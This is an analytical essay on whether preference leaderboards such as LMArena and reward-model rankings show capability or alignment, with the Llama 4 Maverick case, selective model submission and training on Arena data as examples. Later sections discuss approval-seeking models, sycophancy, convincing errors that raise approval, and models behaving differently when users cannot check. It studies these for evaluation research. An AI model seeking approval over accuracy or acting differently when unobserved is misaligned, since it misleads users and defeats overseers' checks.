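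| Preference ranking | Plain average, 30 billion parameters or more | Plain average, 70 billion or more | Weighted questions, 70 billion or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness, first reward model | 0.33 | 0.15 | 0.71 |
| Helpfulness, second reward model | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.33 |
| Honesty, first reward model | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.71 |
| Honesty, second reward model | 0.32 | 0.19 | 0.66 |

The correlations tend to be lower among the largest models, as we would expect if their capability varies less, though the margins of error overlap. But reward models, not people, scored the responses in this study, and the honesty rankings came from reward models fitted to GPT-4's judgments. Two reward models meant to measure helpfulness gave very different results, so some of the weakness in the correlations may come from the reward models rather than from any conflict between benchmarks and human taste.

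The last column shows that benchmark answers contain information about which models the reward models favor, and that a plain average obscures this information. The column can't show why certain questions predict preference. Those questions may test skills that people value, or they may just identify models whose developers also worked on presentation.

### Llama 4 Maverick

When Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, its launch statement (reproduced by Willison) cited an LMArena score of 1417 for an "experimental chat version," which was not the version people could download. LMArena then published more than 2,000 of its comparisons and said Meta should have made clearer that it had customized the model for human preference. According to The Decoder (2025), a technology news site, the experimental version's answers were consistently longer and more formatted, with frequent emoticons.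 The released version ranked 32nd when LMArena tested it.

The two versions had the same name and presumably the same base model, so comparing them comes close to isolating the effect of further training. The comparison suggests that tuning for votes can move a model a long way up a leaderboard. Presentation may not explain the whole difference, though, because the experimental version might also have followed instructions better.

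Benchmarks placed the released model higher than voters did. *Llama 4 Maverick*, a page in the research group Epoch AI's database, ranks it 15th of 101 models on a capability index at the time of release. The two lists contain different models, so the ranks aren't directly comparable, but 32nd place on Arena may have understated the released model's capability, and the Arena score of 1417 probably overstated it.

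### Choosing which version to enter

Singh and colleagues identified 27 unreleased models that Meta tested on Arena in the weeks before the launch. A developer who can test many versions privately and publish only the best score can get a higher score. The winning version may be the one voters like best, or it may have had a lucky sample of votes.

To measure luck alone, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of one model without telling Arena. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. They also entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

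Arena replied that the identical copies' margins of error overlapped, so the gap was ordinary noise. Arena is right, and this is consistent with the critics' point that a developer can benefit from noise by hiding the lower score. The two sides disagree about how large the benefit is. Singh and colleagues also ran a simulation, and they report its result as a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note on that simulation, argues that the size of the gain depends entirely on how widely the researchers assumed the versions to differ. Arena estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each.

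A rough calculation supports Arena's number. A score based on 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents has a standard error of about 6 Elo points, so the best of 50 identical entries would score about 14 points too high on average. Votes cast after the release would gradually remove that advantage. Arena said that if a developer had tested more than 10 versions at once, it would mark scores as provisional until 2,000 fresh votes had arrived.

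Fresh votes do not remove the other advantage. If one version uses more emoticons and voters like them, new voters will still prefer it. According to the technical note, this is harmless because part of a benchmark's purpose is to help developers pick the best model. Arena adds in its reply that any sizable gain must come from "substantial model improvements." Both statements hold if "better" means preferred by voters, but not if it means more capable, which is how a reader of the leaderboard may well take it.

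Singh and colleagues also tested what developers might gain by training on Arena's data. They trained one base model three times for the same number of steps, changing only the share of training examples that came from Arena.

| Share of Arena data | Wins against Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

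Wins on ArenaHard more than doubled, while MMLU scores stayed about the same or fell slightly. Arena objects that ArenaHard uses 500 fixed prompts and an AI judge, so the experiment can't establish with certainty how people would vote. The results are still evidence of what that judge prefers, and past work has found that it agrees well with Arena's rankings. The larger uncertainty is what the model learned. MMLU is a multiple-choice test, and a model could become much better at writing code or explaining a recipe without scoring higher on it. Some of the improvement may also have come from familiarity with the prompts, since 7.3% of the prompts Arena sent in December 2024 reappeared word for word in January.

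Both sides had an interest in the outcome. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard, as the paper acknowledges. Arena depends on developers and readers trusting its scores.

### The case for preference rankings

Preference rankings can cover requests that have no answer key. Chiang and colleagues argue that most benchmarks ask closed questions, while people use chatbots for open-ended work that may have no definitive right answer. A fixed set of questions can also leak into a model's training data and stop being a useful test. Arena's users write new prompts every day, in more than 100 languages by early 2024, although Singh and colleagues found that some prompts are repeated.

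The InstructGPT results support this argument well. Classification and question answering, the easiest tasks for standard tests to score, made up only about 18% of what OpenAI's customers asked for, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. The versions of GPT-3 trained on collections of standard tasks lost nearly four in five comparisons to InstructGPT. A developer who relied on those tasks alone would have built a model that its customers liked much less.

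Agreement with other measures also supports the rankings. Voters agree with experts most of the time. Ren and colleagues treat their correlation of 0.621 as a warning about safety claims, but it supports using Arena as a rough guide to capability. Preference comparisons can reveal weaknesses in benchmarks too. Gutierrez and colleagues cite research in which scores on a medical exam benchmark correlated only weakly with models' clinical performance.

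Developers use the rankings to choose between candidate models as well as to advertise finished ones. Near the end of a project, a company often has several versions that are each better at different things, and a clear lead among voters can settle the choice. LMArena defended this use in a statement quoted by The Decoder, saying that if testing helps developers satisfy millions of people, "that's a positive thing." This is probably true for a company that wants a pleasant and useful chatbot, as long as people also benefit from what they like.

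### From approval to alignment

A company might go further and present a high win rate as evidence that its model is aligned. The argument against doing so has four steps:

1. A win shows that raters approved of the outputs they saw, on the prompts they used.
2. Models with different aims can produce the same outputs on those prompts.
3. When the outputs are the same, raters have no way to favor the model with the better aims.
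4. A win is therefore weak evidence about how a model behaves where raters can't see or can't judge.

"Aim" here means whatever consistently steers a model's behavior, including in new situations. Suppose one model aims to give the right number of days and another aims to give whatever answer the user will approve of. If the user has a calendar open, both give the correct answer, 14. If the user has no way to check, the second model might answer 13 in a well-formatted table. Votes from people with calendars therefore can't show which aim a model has.

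Suppose a model that tries to help and a model that seeks only approval each win 70% of their comparisons, while a careless model wins 20%. After one win, the odds that a model is helpful rather than careless are 3.5 times as high as before. But no number of wins changes the odds between the helpful model and the approval seeker, because both win at the same rate. Votes are therefore good evidence against bad aims only when those aims show up in the answers.

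Ouyang and colleagues met this limit when they tried to measure honesty, which requires comparing what a model states with what it believes. They wrote that they couldn't infer a model's beliefs, so they measured whether its statements were true. In Wen and colleagues' experiments, training raised approval without raising accuracy. We would expect this result if the model had learned to seek approval, but it doesn't prove that the model has that aim, because a model can also learn to produce convincing errors without aiming for approval.

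Even when a model has no hidden aims, behavior that raters like can be harmful on other prompts. InstructGPT produced fewer toxic responses than GPT-3 when asked to be respectful, but its responses were much more toxic than GPT-3's when a prompt asked for toxic text, because it had become better at following instructions. Raters who saw only ordinary requests would have approved of this obedience, which also made the model more dangerous when used maliciously. Similarly, in Ren and colleagues' data, more capable models tended to rank higher with voters and also to be more sycophantic.

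### The reply that approved behavior is part of alignment

A defender of preference training can accept all four steps and still object to the conclusion drawn from them. Ouyang and colleagues define an aligned model as one that acts as its users intend. A model that can write the frog story but lists story ideas instead fails by this definition, and one that writes the story has improved. Labelers could see that improvement, so their votes measured part of alignment directly. The improvement also carried over to French requests and questions about code, which were rare in the training data, and this is some evidence about behavior beyond what the labelers had judged.

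This reply also answers part of Ren and colleagues' criticism. They argue that people prefer smarter models, so training a model to satisfy preferences amounts to making it smarter, and the distinction between alignment and capability doesn't matter in practice. Their data fit this view across models that vary widely in size. But in the InstructGPT comparison, where the base model stayed the same, approval rose enormously while scores on several capability tests fell. A correlation across different models can't rule out an effect that appears when the same model is compared before and after training.

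Defenders can add that the four steps show only that a model could have a hidden aim that votes wouldn't reveal. They give no reason to think that a particular model has one. Ouyang and colleagues prefer to improve existing models and see what happens, because this shows which methods work. They concede that this approach doesn't directly address problems that would arise only with systems more capable than people.

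The reply is convincing about behavior that people can observe and judge, and how much that covers depends on who judges. Ouyang and colleagues relied on about 40 labelers and don't claim to have captured human values in general. They point out that an OpenAI customer might want a model that keeps users on its platform for as long as possible, which those users may not want.

The reply doesn't address the part of the definition about what a model does when nobody can check. To study that, a researcher needs to know something the model's user doesn't. For example, the researcher could ask how many days there are from February 20 to March 5, 2028, telling the model in some trials that the user will check the answer against a calendar and in others that the user can't check it. If the model were wrong more often when told the user couldn't check, that would be evidence of a problem that votes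 would not have revealed. If its accuracy stayed the same, that would be only modest evidence in its favor, since a model that recognized the test might still behave differently outside it.
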